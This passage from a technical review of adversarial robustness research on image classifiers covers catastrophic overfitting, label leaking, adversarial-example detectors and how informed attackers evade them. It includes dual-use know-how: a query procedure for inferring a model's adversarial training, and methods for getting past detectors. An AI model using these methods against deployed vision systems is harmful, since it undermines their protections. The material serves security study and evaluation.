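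Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, dispute this interpretation. A second set of normalisation layers adds both separate statistics, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and a separate weight and bias, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The researchers separated the effects of these two changes in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with mixed batches. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, using the adversarial set wherever the model had two.

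| Statistics $\mu,\sigma$ | Weight and bias $\gamma,\beta$ | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) | Robust accuracy at 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 7.03 | 0.48 |
| Separate | Separate | 46.19 | 23.14 |
| Shared | Separate | 44.63 | 23.43 |
| Separate | Shared | 42.96 | 10.64 |

Separate weights and biases are enough at both perturbation budgets. Separate statistics alone do nearly as well at 8/255 but less than half as well at 16/255. In another run, normalising the perturbed images with the statistics of clean ones throughout training hardly changed robust accuracy.

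They also found a flaw in the earlier comparison of means and variances. The two sets of statistics came from passes with different weights and biases, which change the values that reach later layers. When both kinds of picture went through the network with the same ones, the gap almost disappeared. In an ordinary network, perturbations of 16/255 shifted the statistics about as much as random noise of the same size, although the noise left accuracy at 86.6% and the perturbations reduced it to zero.

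Zhang and colleagues conclude that mixed training gives the network two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness, which compete for the same weights. As evidence, they kept a single set of normalisation layers and added a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed versions of an image, and robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 16/255 rose from 0.48% to 23.6%.

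Their case is strong for CIFAR-10 but less complete for ImageNet. Xie and Yuille also tried group normalisation, which computes statistics separately for each picture and has only one set of weights and biases. With it, mixed training reached 39.0% robust accuracy, so at least in that experiment the network didn't need separate weights for the two tasks.

Neither paper shows that a network recognises an attack unaided, because the experimenter chose which set of layers to use. A difference in averages over many pictures is also weak evidence that a single picture can be classed as clean or perturbed. The failure of mixed training is more suggestive of such recognition. At 16/255, the CIFAR-10 network with everything shared had 93.7% accuracy on clean pictures and 29.9% under ten-step PGD, the attack used in training, but almost none under AutoAttack. A network could produce this result by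 treating pictures altered by the training attack as a special case. Neither group tested that explanation, but work on single-step attacks has come closer.

### Label leaking

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step version of PGD. It changes every pixel value by the full budget, in the direction that raises the loss for the correct label.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an Inception v3 network on a mixture of clean and FGSM pictures from ImageNet. The network then classified FGSM pictures more accurately than clean ones. The table compares this network with one trained and tested on a single-step attack that pushes the picture towards the label the network considers least likely, without using the correct label. Budgets are on a scale of 0 to 255.

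| Attack in training and test | Clean (%) | Budget 2 (%) | Budget 4 (%) | Budget 8 (%) | Budget 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, uses the correct label | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| Towards the least likely label | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

After adversarial training, a network can classify attacked pictures more accurately than clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to label leaking, in which FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation and the network learns to infer the label from that perturbation.

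A model with two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and the score $w\cdot x$ shows how this can happen. Its FGSM perturbation is $-\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which takes only two values, one for each label. The perturbation always lowers the correct label's score, so the weighted sum can't benefit from it. But a deeper network could add a channel that responds to this pattern and use it to restore the correct answer.

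The label leak disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues trained with attacks that took several small steps or didn't use the correct label. They suspect that multi-step attacks produce perturbations too varied for the network to recognise. Removing the leak still did not make single-step training effective against stronger attacks. The network trained on single-step attacks targeting the least likely label kept only 3.0% accuracy under a multi-step version with a budget of 8, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network.

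*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy on perturbed images than on clean ones, even when the attack didn't have the correct labels. Label leaking can't explain this result, since it requires perturbations made with the correct labels. In a certain range of perturbation sizes, the gradients at the clean and perturbed images were slightly negatively correlated. The loss surface may therefore curve so much that a full step in the direction that initially raises the loss ends up lowering it. Higher accuracy on perturbed images is thus only weak evidence that the network recognizes the perturbations, because it could also result from an attack that lowers the loss by mistake.

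### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also fail suddenly, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. Partway through an apparently successful run, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack stays the same or rises. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) stresses that the model overfits to a weak attack, whereas in ordinary overfitting it overfits to the training images.

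*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. At its most robust, the network had 54.7% accuracy on clean images, 34.3% under FGSM and 26.0% under ten-step PGD. By the end of training, clean accuracy had risen to 80.8% and FGSM accuracy to 76.6%, but PGD accuracy had fallen to zero, so a developer who tested only with FGSM would have thought the network was improving.

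In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) present the clearest evidence that such a network recognises the attack. They assigned each picture a random label, added the FGSM perturbation computed for that label, and checked whether the network predicted the label. This perturbation pushes the picture away from the random label, so a normal network should predict that label less than 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. After catastrophic overfitting, the network predicted it for up to about 40% of pictures with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and for over 90% with 16/255, where it was classifying mainly by the perturbation.

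He and colleagues also located much of this ability in a single channel. They removed the channel whose values varied most among the 64 in the first layer of a network trained at 8/255. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by 0.4 percentage points. The same operation on a healthy network reduced accuracy under FGSM by 2.6 points. When they continued training without the channel, the network regained some robustness to PGD before overfitting again.

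This recognition is narrow. On one test picture, small FGSM steps fooled the network, and it returned the label used in the attack only when the steps were close in size to the training budget. PGD perturbations fool such a network almost every time. The ability therefore offers no protection, but it shows that a network can learn an attack's pattern when training rewards it.

Zhao and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor, in which an attacker trains a network to give a certain label whenever a picture contains a hidden trigger. They suggest that the FGSM perturbations for each class share a pattern that works as a weak trigger. To test this, they averaged each class's perturbations and added a term to the training objective that pushes new perturbations away from that average. Catastrophic overfitting did not occur, and the network finished with 73.3% accuracy on clean images and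 34.0% under a ten-step PGD attack.

Many other changes to the training objective also prevent the collapse, which makes the test less conclusive. The group's own measurements also fit the idea poorly, because the perturbations for different classes were distinguishable in healthy networks but overlapped completely in collapsed ones. Zhao and colleagues accept that the trigger can make up only a small part of each perturbation.

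Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, offers an explanation that doesn't require recognition. Pan saved a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches during FGSM training with a budget of 8/255. Between two consecutive copies, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the network's weights remained robust throughout. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed network's weights. Along this path, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value.

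On this account, the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift. Over the same 100 batches, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0. The single-step attack had become useless, and the network was effectively training on clean images. The sharply curved loss surfaces that Tramèr and colleagues found after single-step training also make single-step attacks ineffective.

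A perturbation that no longer fools the network can still carry a label, so Pan's measurements don't contradict the random-label test. The two may describe successive stages. He and colleagues found that the share of random labels returned kept rising as training continued after the collapse, which would make sense if drift first disabled the attack and the network then learned its pattern. Pan's account assumes that drift has no preferred direction, but Pan writes that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, and the account doesn't explain what gives the drift its direction there. Running the random-label test on copies of the network saved at short intervals during the collapse would show whether the network learns to recognize the perturbation before or after it loses robustness.

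Other explanations focus on features in the images. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) added non-robust patterns to training images that made them easy to classify. The collapse then occurred at much smaller perturbation budgets than usual, so the data must matter as well as the attack. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which stop single-step attacks without making the network robust. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. These accounts are compatible with the idea that the network recognizes the attack, since inferring labels from perturbations would be one such shortcut,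 and the network could then rely less on other features.

### Filters, confidence and privacy

Multi-step adversarial training usually avoids this collapse, but it also changes the network in measurable ways. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared 71 publicly available robust models with ordinary models of the same 13 architectures. The models contain about 616 million 3×3 filters, each of which combines a pixel with its eight neighbours.

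Robust models have more varied filters than ordinary models. A single basic shape accounts for 67% of the variation among ordinary filters but only 39% among robust ones. Robust models also have fewer filters with weights close to zero, which contribute almost nothing to the output. The differences are largest in the first layer and in the deepest ones. Late filters in ordinary models mostly resemble a simple blur, while those in robust models have more complex shapes.

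Many first-layer filters in robust models use only the central pixel and take a weighted sum of its colour values. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters work with the next operation, which sets negative values to zero, to remove small perturbations. For example, if a filter subtracts 0.1 from a pixel value, values of 0.04 and 0.07 both become zero, so a perturbation that changes one into the other has no effect. Plots of the filters' output for one robust model showed perturbations disappearing from parts of a picture in this way. Perturbations still get through where the values are larger than the amount subtracted.

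The next table shows how much the two kinds of model differ. The divergence compares the distributions of filter shapes and is zero if they are identical. Robust accuracy is measured with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Data | Filter divergence | Clean accuracy, ordinary (%) | Clean accuracy, robust (%) | Robust accuracy, robust models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
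| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 92.2 | 86.9 | 56.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 72.7 | 62.2 | 29.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.01 | 78.5 | 60.7 | 30.8 |

On CIFAR-10 the filters might reveal that a developer used adversarial training, but on ImageNet the filter distributions of robust and ordinary models are almost the same. The ImageNet figure leaves out the first layer, where the filters are larger than three by three, and the ImageNet models also have far fewer three-by-three filters. Some robust models had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts lacked, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference. Gavrikov and Keuper didn't test how often someone could correctly tell from a single model's filters whether it was adversarially trained.

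Adversarial training also affects confidence, the probability that a model gives to the label it returns. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Ordinary networks are often overconfident. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) reported that adversarially trained models are much less overconfident, even on clean images.

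The training loss gives a reason to expect this. If a model is right on a share $a$ of similar inputs and gives its answer the probability $p$, its average loss, treating all other labels as one, is

$$-a\log p-(1-a)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=a$. A model that gets 57% of attacked pictures right therefore does best with about 57% confidence on them. If it can't tell clean pictures from attacked ones, it will be similarly cautious on clean pictures, where it might be right 87% of the time. High confidence on clean pictures and low confidence on attacked ones would be a sign that the model separates the two, although attacked pictures may simply lie closer to the decision boundary.

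A model's confidence can also reveal which pictures it was trained on. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a picture tries to find out whether it was in the training set, for instance by guessing "yes" whenever the model's confidence is above a threshold. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Song, Shokri and Mittal reported that such guesses were right about 57% of the time for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 75% for an adversarially trained one, compared with 50% for random guessing. Across their tests, adversarial defences increased the attacker's advantage over chance by up to 4.5 times.

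The adversarially trained network withstood attack on about 96% of its training images but on fewer than half of the test images. Its robustness was largely specific to the images it had trained on, which made them easier to identify as training data. This fits Metzen's finding that training against singular perturbations carries over poorly to unseen inputs.

### What an outsider could learn from queries

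Someone who can only send images to a model and read its answers can't examine its filters. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) showed that a sequence of queries can still expose a model's architecture, its optimisation procedure and facts about its training data. Its examples don't include adversarial training. No study up to 2026 appears to have tested directly whether queries can identify an adversarially trained model, or the attack used in its training.

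Indirect evidence suggests that an outsider could often tell whether a model is robust. Zhang and colleagues reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 94% accuracy to zero with perturbations of 8/255, while the robust CIFAR-10 models in the filter study kept 56.7% accuracy on average. An outsider could use attacks that need only the model's outputs, such as one of the four in AutoAttack. These are less efficient than white-box attacks, but the accuracy gap between ordinary and robust models is so wide that a few dozen images might be enough to tell them apart.

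Robustness doesn't prove that a model was adversarially trained. Certified training and randomized smoothing also make models robust, and a filter that cleans up incoming pictures could look similar from outside. An outsider could estimate a model's gradients from its scores, but gradients that resemble the target class also occur in smoothed models. Low clean accuracy is even weaker evidence, since a small network or poor data could explain it. A robustness test also misses adversarially trained models with catastrophic overfitting, because they are about as vulnerable to strong attacks as ordinary models.

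Those models may be the easiest to identify by other means. An outsider who receives a score for every label could adapt the random-label test:

1. Change one pixel value at a time and record how the scores respond. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so this takes 3,073 queries and gives approximate gradients for all ten labels.
2. Compute the FGSM perturbation for a randomly chosen label and add it to the picture.
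3. Check whether the model returns that label, and repeat with other pictures and step sizes.

A model that returned the chosen label much more than 10% of the time would almost certainly have had single-step training, and the step size at which it began to do so might reveal the training budget. Both inferences extrapolate from experiments with full access to the network. Estimated gradients contain errors, especially if the model rounds its scores, and nobody seems to have checked whether the pattern still appears despite those errors.

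Researchers have reported no comparable signature of multi-step training. The largest perturbation a model withstands is a poor guide to its training budget, since Mummadi and colleagues' networks resisted universal perturbations far larger than those used in training. An outsider could at best compare the unknown model with many reference models trained in known ways.

Inferring how a model was trained would help an attacker. Oh and colleagues used details they had inferred about a model to produce adversarial images that were more effective against it. An attacker who recognised single-step training would know that an attack with a few more steps is likely to defeat the model.

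## Detectors trained to spot adversarial inputs, and attackers who know of them

After catastrophic overfitting, a classifier can recognise the attack used in its training, but this happens by accident and gives no protection. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a separate network only to detect adversarial inputs. Such a detector lets a system refuse to act on a suspicious image, though it doesn't recover the correct label. A face recognition system, for example, can ask a person to check the identity.

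### A small network on a frozen classifier

The detector reads the classifier's hidden activations instead of the picture itself. Metzen and colleagues built it as follows:

1. Train a classifier on clean pictures in the usual way. For CIFAR-10 this was a 32-layer residual network with 91.3% accuracy.
2. Attack every training picture once and store the result next to the original. This doubles the data set, and half of it is now adversarial.
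3. Freeze the classifier's weights.
4. Attach a small convolutional network to one of the classifier's hidden layers. From that layer's activations it computes a number $p$ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the input is adversarial.
5. Train only the small network, so that $p$ is high on attacked pictures and low on clean ones.

Because the classifier's weights stay frozen, its outputs don't change and the stored attacks still fool it. For most attacks, the detector worked best when attached to a middle layer, where the features are already fairly abstract but still have full spatial resolution. Against DeepFool, a later layer worked better.

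The group measured detectability as the detector's accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked pictures, where guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, they tested FGSM, DeepFool, and a ten-step attack similar to PGD. The per-pixel budgets ran from 1 to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, too small for a person to notice. Detectability was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for those that cut it below 10%. Larger budgets fooled the classifier more often but were easier to detect.

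Detectors trained on strong attacks usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. A detector trained on small perturbations also recognised larger ones from the same attack, but one trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones. Similarly, training on the ten-step attack prepared a detector for FGSM, but training on FGSM did not prepare one for the ten-step attack. DeepFool was an exception on CIFAR-10. It was among the strongest attacks, but detectors trained on it did badly on the others.

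The group repeated the test on ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes with a different classifier, VGG16. A detector trained on FGSM reached 89% on FGSM but only 61% on the Euclidean version of DeepFool. One trained on that version of DeepFool reached 85% on it and 84% on FGSM.

Detectability on ImageNet was at least 85% in every setting except one, where it stayed at chance. In that setting, the ten-step attack had a Euclidean budget of 400, which averages about 1 per pixel value for a 224 by 224 picture. A detector trained on perturbations three times as large identified these smaller ones with 78% accuracy, so they did have a recognisable pattern, which the detector trained on them had failed to learn.

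Metzen and colleagues attribute detection to the direction in which attacks move a picture, which is slightly away from natural pictures and towards a nearby decision boundary. A small network can learn to recognise such directions only if they are similar across pictures. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks learned real classes from perturbations alone, also point to such regularity. But the regularity could come from the attack algorithm. Many perturbations can fool the classifier on a given picture, and an attacker trying to avoid detection might choose an unusual one.

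### An attacker who targets the detector too

Metzen and colleagues tested such an informed attacker themselves. The attacker tries to increase a weighted sum of two losses: the classifier's loss on the correct label and the detector's loss on the label "adversarial". A parameter $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight on the detector's loss. The group counted only perturbations that fooled the classifier, since an attacker who only wants to get past the detector can leave the image unchanged.

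With $\sigma$ at 0.3 or 0.4 and a budget of 1, detectability fell close to chance while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. The detector had learned the features of ordinary attacks, and a slightly different search produced perturbations that lacked them.

The group then trained a second detector against informed attackers. For every batch, they attacked about half of the pictures afresh, drawing $\sigma$ at random each time. With $D_\phi$ for the detector with weights $\phi$, $\ell$ for its loss, and the labels 0 for clean and 1 for adversarial, this amounts to

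$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\,\ell\big(D_\phi(x),0\big)+\tfrac12\,\ell\big(D_\phi(x+\delta_\phi),1\big)\Big],$$

$$\delta_\phi\approx\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;(1-\sigma)\,L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)+\sigma\,\ell\big(D_\phi(x+\delta),1\big).$$

This is adversarial training applied to the detector instead of the classifier. The classifier's weights $\theta$ stay fixed while the detector's weights change. The attack starts again from the current detector each time, so the detector can't succeed just by memorising a stored set of perturbations. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the attacker doesn't maximise exactly the loss that the developer minimises, because the perturbation must also fool the classifier.

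The hardened detector's detectability stayed above 70% for every $\sigma$ tested. If its two kinds of error were equally common, it would still miss up to 30% of attacks and flag up to 30% of clean images. The published test also covers only a budget of 1, the smallest whole step on the scale.

Metzen and colleagues give two possible reasons for the improvement. Fewer perturbations may fool both networks at once, or those that do may be so irregular that they are hard to find with a gradient-based search. In the second case, a better search would find more of them and lower the 70%.

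### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

Within months, Carlini and Wagner (2017) supplied a better search for adversarial inputs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They tested ten detection schemes from seven papers, including the one by Metzen's group, under three assumptions about what the attacker knows. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has no access to the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about the detector, including its weights.

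Their attack looks for the shortest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that produces a chosen wrong label, so they report both how often the attack succeeds and how long the perturbation has to be. A detector that forces the attacker to make changes people can see can be useful even if the attack always succeeds.

They rebuilt Metzen's detector and confirmed that it catches 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. They then tested it against their own attack, which didn't try to evade the detector. The best version they could train caught 81% of attacked pictures but also flagged 28% of clean ones, a detectability of about 77%. They also found the detector very hard to train, and the results varied with the optimiser and the starting weights.

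A perfect-knowledge attacker evaded the detector completely. The average length of the perturbations rose from 0.169 without the detector to 0.227 with it. If pixel values span a range of 1, the longer perturbation changes each value by only about 1 on average on a scale of 0 to 255, and the attacked pictures remained indistinguishable from the originals. The limited-knowledge attacker developed perturbations against a detector trained on other data. These fooled the real detector 84% of the time, or 98% if they were 28% longer.

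Carlini and Wagner describe training Metzen's detector only on ordinary attacks. Their result refutes the claim that his first detector is secure, which his group had already dropped, but it does not directly test the hardened version.

The other nine schemes did little better. The table includes MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, because several developers had tested only on it. Principal components are the directions in which a data set varies, ranked from most to least variation.

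| What the scheme relies on | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| An extra class for adversarial pictures | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | Always evaded, perturbations 10% longer |
| A second network that reads the pixels | Catches 98% on MNIST | Always evaded, perturbations 13% longer |
| A second network that reads a hidden layer (Metzen) | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Evaded, perturbations 34% longer |
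| Weight on minor principal components | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
| Discarding minor principal components | No separate test | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of hidden layers | Catches 56% on CIFAR-10, with 40% false alarms | Already failed |
| A statistical comparison of whole sets of pictures | Fails, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | Already failed |
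| How typical the last hidden layer looks | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST, perturbations 86% longer |
| Agreement between randomised runs | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Evaded 98% of the time, perturbations about five times as long on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the picture first | Undoes 80% of weak attacks | Evaded, perturbations no longer |

Some detectors worked because of quirks of the dataset rather than properties of adversarial perturbations. For example, the minor principal components seemed to separate attacked MNIST digits from clean ones almost perfectly. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the images' borders, where nearly every pixel of a clean image is exactly zero, while ordinary attacks change border pixels slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

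On CIFAR-10, the typicality test scored the attacked picture as more natural than the original in 80% of cases.

The blur result is relevant to Metzen's later finding that blurring undoes perturbations more easily after adversarial training. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours is equivalent to adding a convolutional layer at the front of the network. An attacker who knows about the blur can therefore attack the longer network, and on these undefended classifiers the perturbations didn't need to be any larger.

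The most effective defense used randomness. It runs the classifier many times, each time switching off a random set of neurons, and flags images on which the runs disagree. To evade it, an attacker needs a perturbation that works on all these variants, which is about as hard as attacking a network whose weights are unknown. This required larger perturbations, but they were still invisible on CIFAR-10.

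### The odds test

A detector can also exploit the fragility of adversarial perturbations. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed such a test in 2019, and *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) describes and attacks it. The test adds random noise to the picture and measures changes in the logits, the scores from which the network computes its probabilities. If an attack has altered a cat picture just enough for the network to label it "dog", noise should partly undo the effect and raise the score for "cat".

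Write $z_j(x)$ for the logit of label $j$ and $k$ for the label that the network returns. For every other label $j$, the test computes how much random noise $\eta$ favours it:

$$g_j(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[\big(z_j(x+\eta)-z_k(x+\eta)\big)-\big(z_j(x)-z_k(x)\big)\Big].$$

The test measures how much noise changes the gap between two labels' logits, subtracts the mean change on clean pictures, and divides by the standard deviation. It flags the picture if the result exceeds a threshold for any label. For instance, an attacked picture of a cat might have logits of 12 for "dog" and 8 for "cat", and on average 9 and 10 after noise. The gap has moved by 5 in favour of "cat". If noise moves the same gap by an average of 1 on clean dog pictures, with a standard deviation of 1, the attacked picture is four standard deviations above the clean mean. The test would flag it and suggest "cat" as the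 correct label.

Hosseini and colleagues report that the original paper claimed the test caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1% false alarms. They confirmed most of this on a 56-layer network with perturbations of 8/255. With suitable noise, the test caught about 97% of ordinary attacks at the same false alarm rate. A small network given the same logits, with and without noise, did better.

The paper that proposed the test had also suggested one informed attack, which looks for perturbations that still work, on average, after noise is added. Its success depended on the noise level: at one level it cut the detection rate from 96.6% to 3.6%, with 1% false alarms, but at the strongest level the test still caught 77.6% of adversarial inputs. Someone who tried only this attack could have concluded that the right amount of noise makes the test fairly robust.

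Hosseini and colleagues changed the attacker's goal to imitating the typical logits of clean pictures from the target class, both with and without noise. Their attack reduced the detection rate to at most 2.2% at every noise level, even with a 5% false alarm rate. Noise therefore undoes many adversarial perturbations, but attackers can make ones that withstand it. Expectation Over Transformation had shown something similar for rotation and lighting.

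They then tried to repair the detector by training it on the imitation attack. It caught 62.7% of those attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, but only 1.7% once the attacker targeted the new detector as well. Twenty-five rounds of attack and retraining raised that 1.7% to just 2.9%. This is below the false alarm rate, so the detector flagged attacked pictures less often than clean ones.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits can't support a robust detector. The experiment is strong evidence against this design, but it used a weak form of adversarial training. The detector's input was only 20 numbers per picture, ten logits without noise and ten with it. Each round used 1,000 attacked pictures, all computed before that round's training. Hayes and Danezis had seen a similar cycle stall with universal perturbations.

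### Detectors trained against informed attackers

In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) make the most optimistic case for adversarially trained detectors. Their method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged and fine-tunes a full-sized image network as the detector. Each training batch contains clean images and copies newly perturbed to fool both the classifier and the detector. They tested six architectures on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 50 ImageNet classes, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

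The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked picture gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Before RADAR, every detector had an AUC of 1.00 against ordinary PGD. Against informed attacks, the average was about 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00 on the other two datasets, meaning attacked pictures almost always scored as less suspicious than clean ones. After RADAR, the AUC was at least 0.94 in every test. With the threshold set at 5% false alarms, informed attacks succeeded between 84% and 99% of the time on average before RADAR, and at most 6% of the time after it.

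The same paper contains signs that the attacks behind these figures were too weak. Lapid and colleagues found that attacks generally succeeded less often as the budget grew. A budget is an upper limit, so every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 16/255, and the best attack at the larger budget can't do worse. If the measured success falls, the search is missing successful perturbations.

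The ImageNet results for the ResNet-18 detector are similarly odd. The classifier and detector together kept 61.1% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 68.6% under the informed attack. An attacker who knows about the detector can always use ordinary PGD, so the second figure should be no higher than the first.

Lapid and colleagues also observed that the attacker's search, which used to reach its goal within a few steps, now stopped far from it. They take this as evidence of robustness, but a search stuck on a flat part of the loss surface would look the same. The tests therefore can't establish whether the detectors are robust, and no independent group appears to have re-tested them.

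A later design gave much more modest results. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, use a second classifier, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the first. They train it to give the correct label on pictures that fool the first classifier and are also difficult for the verifier itself. If $\hat y(x)$ is the label from the first classifier and $P_\phi$ the verifier's probability, the suspicion score is

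$$A(x)=1-P_\phi\big(\hat y(x)\mid x\big).$$

When the first classifier returns "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 5%, the score is 0.95. The system rejects the picture if the score exceeds that label's threshold, which is set to reject about 5% of clean pictures.

The next table shows the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the detector. The attacker always knew about the detector. "Other detectors" are four common types based on the classifier's confidence or hidden activations.

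| Data | Verifier, change of up to 8/255 per pixel value (%) | Other detectors, same budget (%) | Verifier, Euclidean length of up to 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2 | 98.0 to 100 | 95.6 |
| SVHN | 56.9 | 97.0 to 98.6 | 94.5 |
| STL-10 | 51.3 | 99.7 to 100 | 37.6 |

Nearly all of the verifier's advantage comes from adversarial training. In one CIFAR-10 run, removing it raised the share of attacks that got through from 53.8% to 99.8%. Making the training attacks also imitate the hidden activations of the target class improved accuracy on clean images but made the verifier easier to evade.

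The last column isn't directly comparable between data sets. On CIFAR-10, changing every pixel value by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of 1.74, so the Euclidean attack, with its limit of 3, was much larger. STL-10 pictures are originally 96 by 96 pixels, and at that size the same per-pixel change has a length of 5.2. The Euclidean attack was then the smaller one, which may be why the verifier resisted it better.

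Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran all these tests themselves, so a stronger attack could still lower the figures. But the figures are more credible than RADAR's because three different per-pixel attacks, two of them absent from training, produced almost the same results. The verifier is essentially an adversarially trained classifier working beside an ordinary one. It caught a little under half of the attacks, which is plausible if robust detection is about as hard as robust classification.

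### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most recent evaluations of detectors still come from people who have developed one themselves. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a detector that needs only clean pictures for training. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues noticed that an attack often changes a picture's hidden representation sharply at one or two layers, instead of gradually throughout the network. Their detector tries to reconstruct earlier layers from the last one and checks for unusually large errors. It also checks whether slight changes to the picture alter the output more than they should. Against ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, its AUC was mostly above 0.99.

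The detector was compared with five earlier ones, published between 2019 and 2024, under an attack from earlier work that tries to fool both the classifier and the detector. Each step of the attack towards one of these goals is chosen so that it doesn't undo progress on the other. Robust accuracy here is the share of correctly classified pictures on which the attacker failed to fool the classifier and detector together, with the detector's threshold set to give 5% false alarms.

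| Detector | Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.01 (%) | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 75.4 | 33.7 |
| BEYOND | 88.4 | 13.8 |
| DLA | 62.6 | 0 |
| SID | 6.9 | 0 |
| SPAM | 1.2 | 0 |
| Trapdoor | 0 | 0 |

Raising the budget from 0.01 (about 2.6/255) to the usual 8/255 reduces three more detectors to zero and drops BEYOND from first place to a distant second, so a result at a single small budget is weak evidence of robustness. Some figures for older detectors appear to come from earlier reports, and Yun and colleagues have a stake in the ranking.

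They tested their own detector more strictly, adding a second attack that directly lowers the detector's full score. This reduced its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 33.7% to between 20.7% and 23.4%, so the first attack had overstated the robustness by at least ten percentage points. Lapid and colleagues used the first attack both to train and to test RADAR. The detector of Yun and colleagues scored much higher when they attached it to an adversarially trained classifier.

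*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) makes a broader comparison of defences against printed patches that hide objects from a camera system, and reports that informed attacks can substantially weaken most of them. Among the defences that locate the patch and remove it, only PAD was largely unaffected. The paper attributes this to PAD's large, complicated segmentation model, which makes it hard for an attacker to compute useful gradients. Another defence held up relatively well because it uses a random process.

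Obstructing gradients is an unreliable defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on it, and that Athalye and two colleagues bypassed all seven. A later group, led by Tramèr, broke thirteen more defences published between 2018 and 2020. The paper finds no defence in 2026 that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. It counts adversarial training among the few methods that withstand informed attacks, but notes that it scales poorly to large models and protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training.

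### What a sound evaluation contains

Carlini and Wagner ended their study with recommendations, and the later cases show why each is needed. The first is to test the whole system against an attacker who knows the detector, counting an attack as successful only when the same perturbation fools the classifier and passes the detector. A detector must first catch ordinary PGD attacks at a high rate, but nearly every broken detector described above would have done so.

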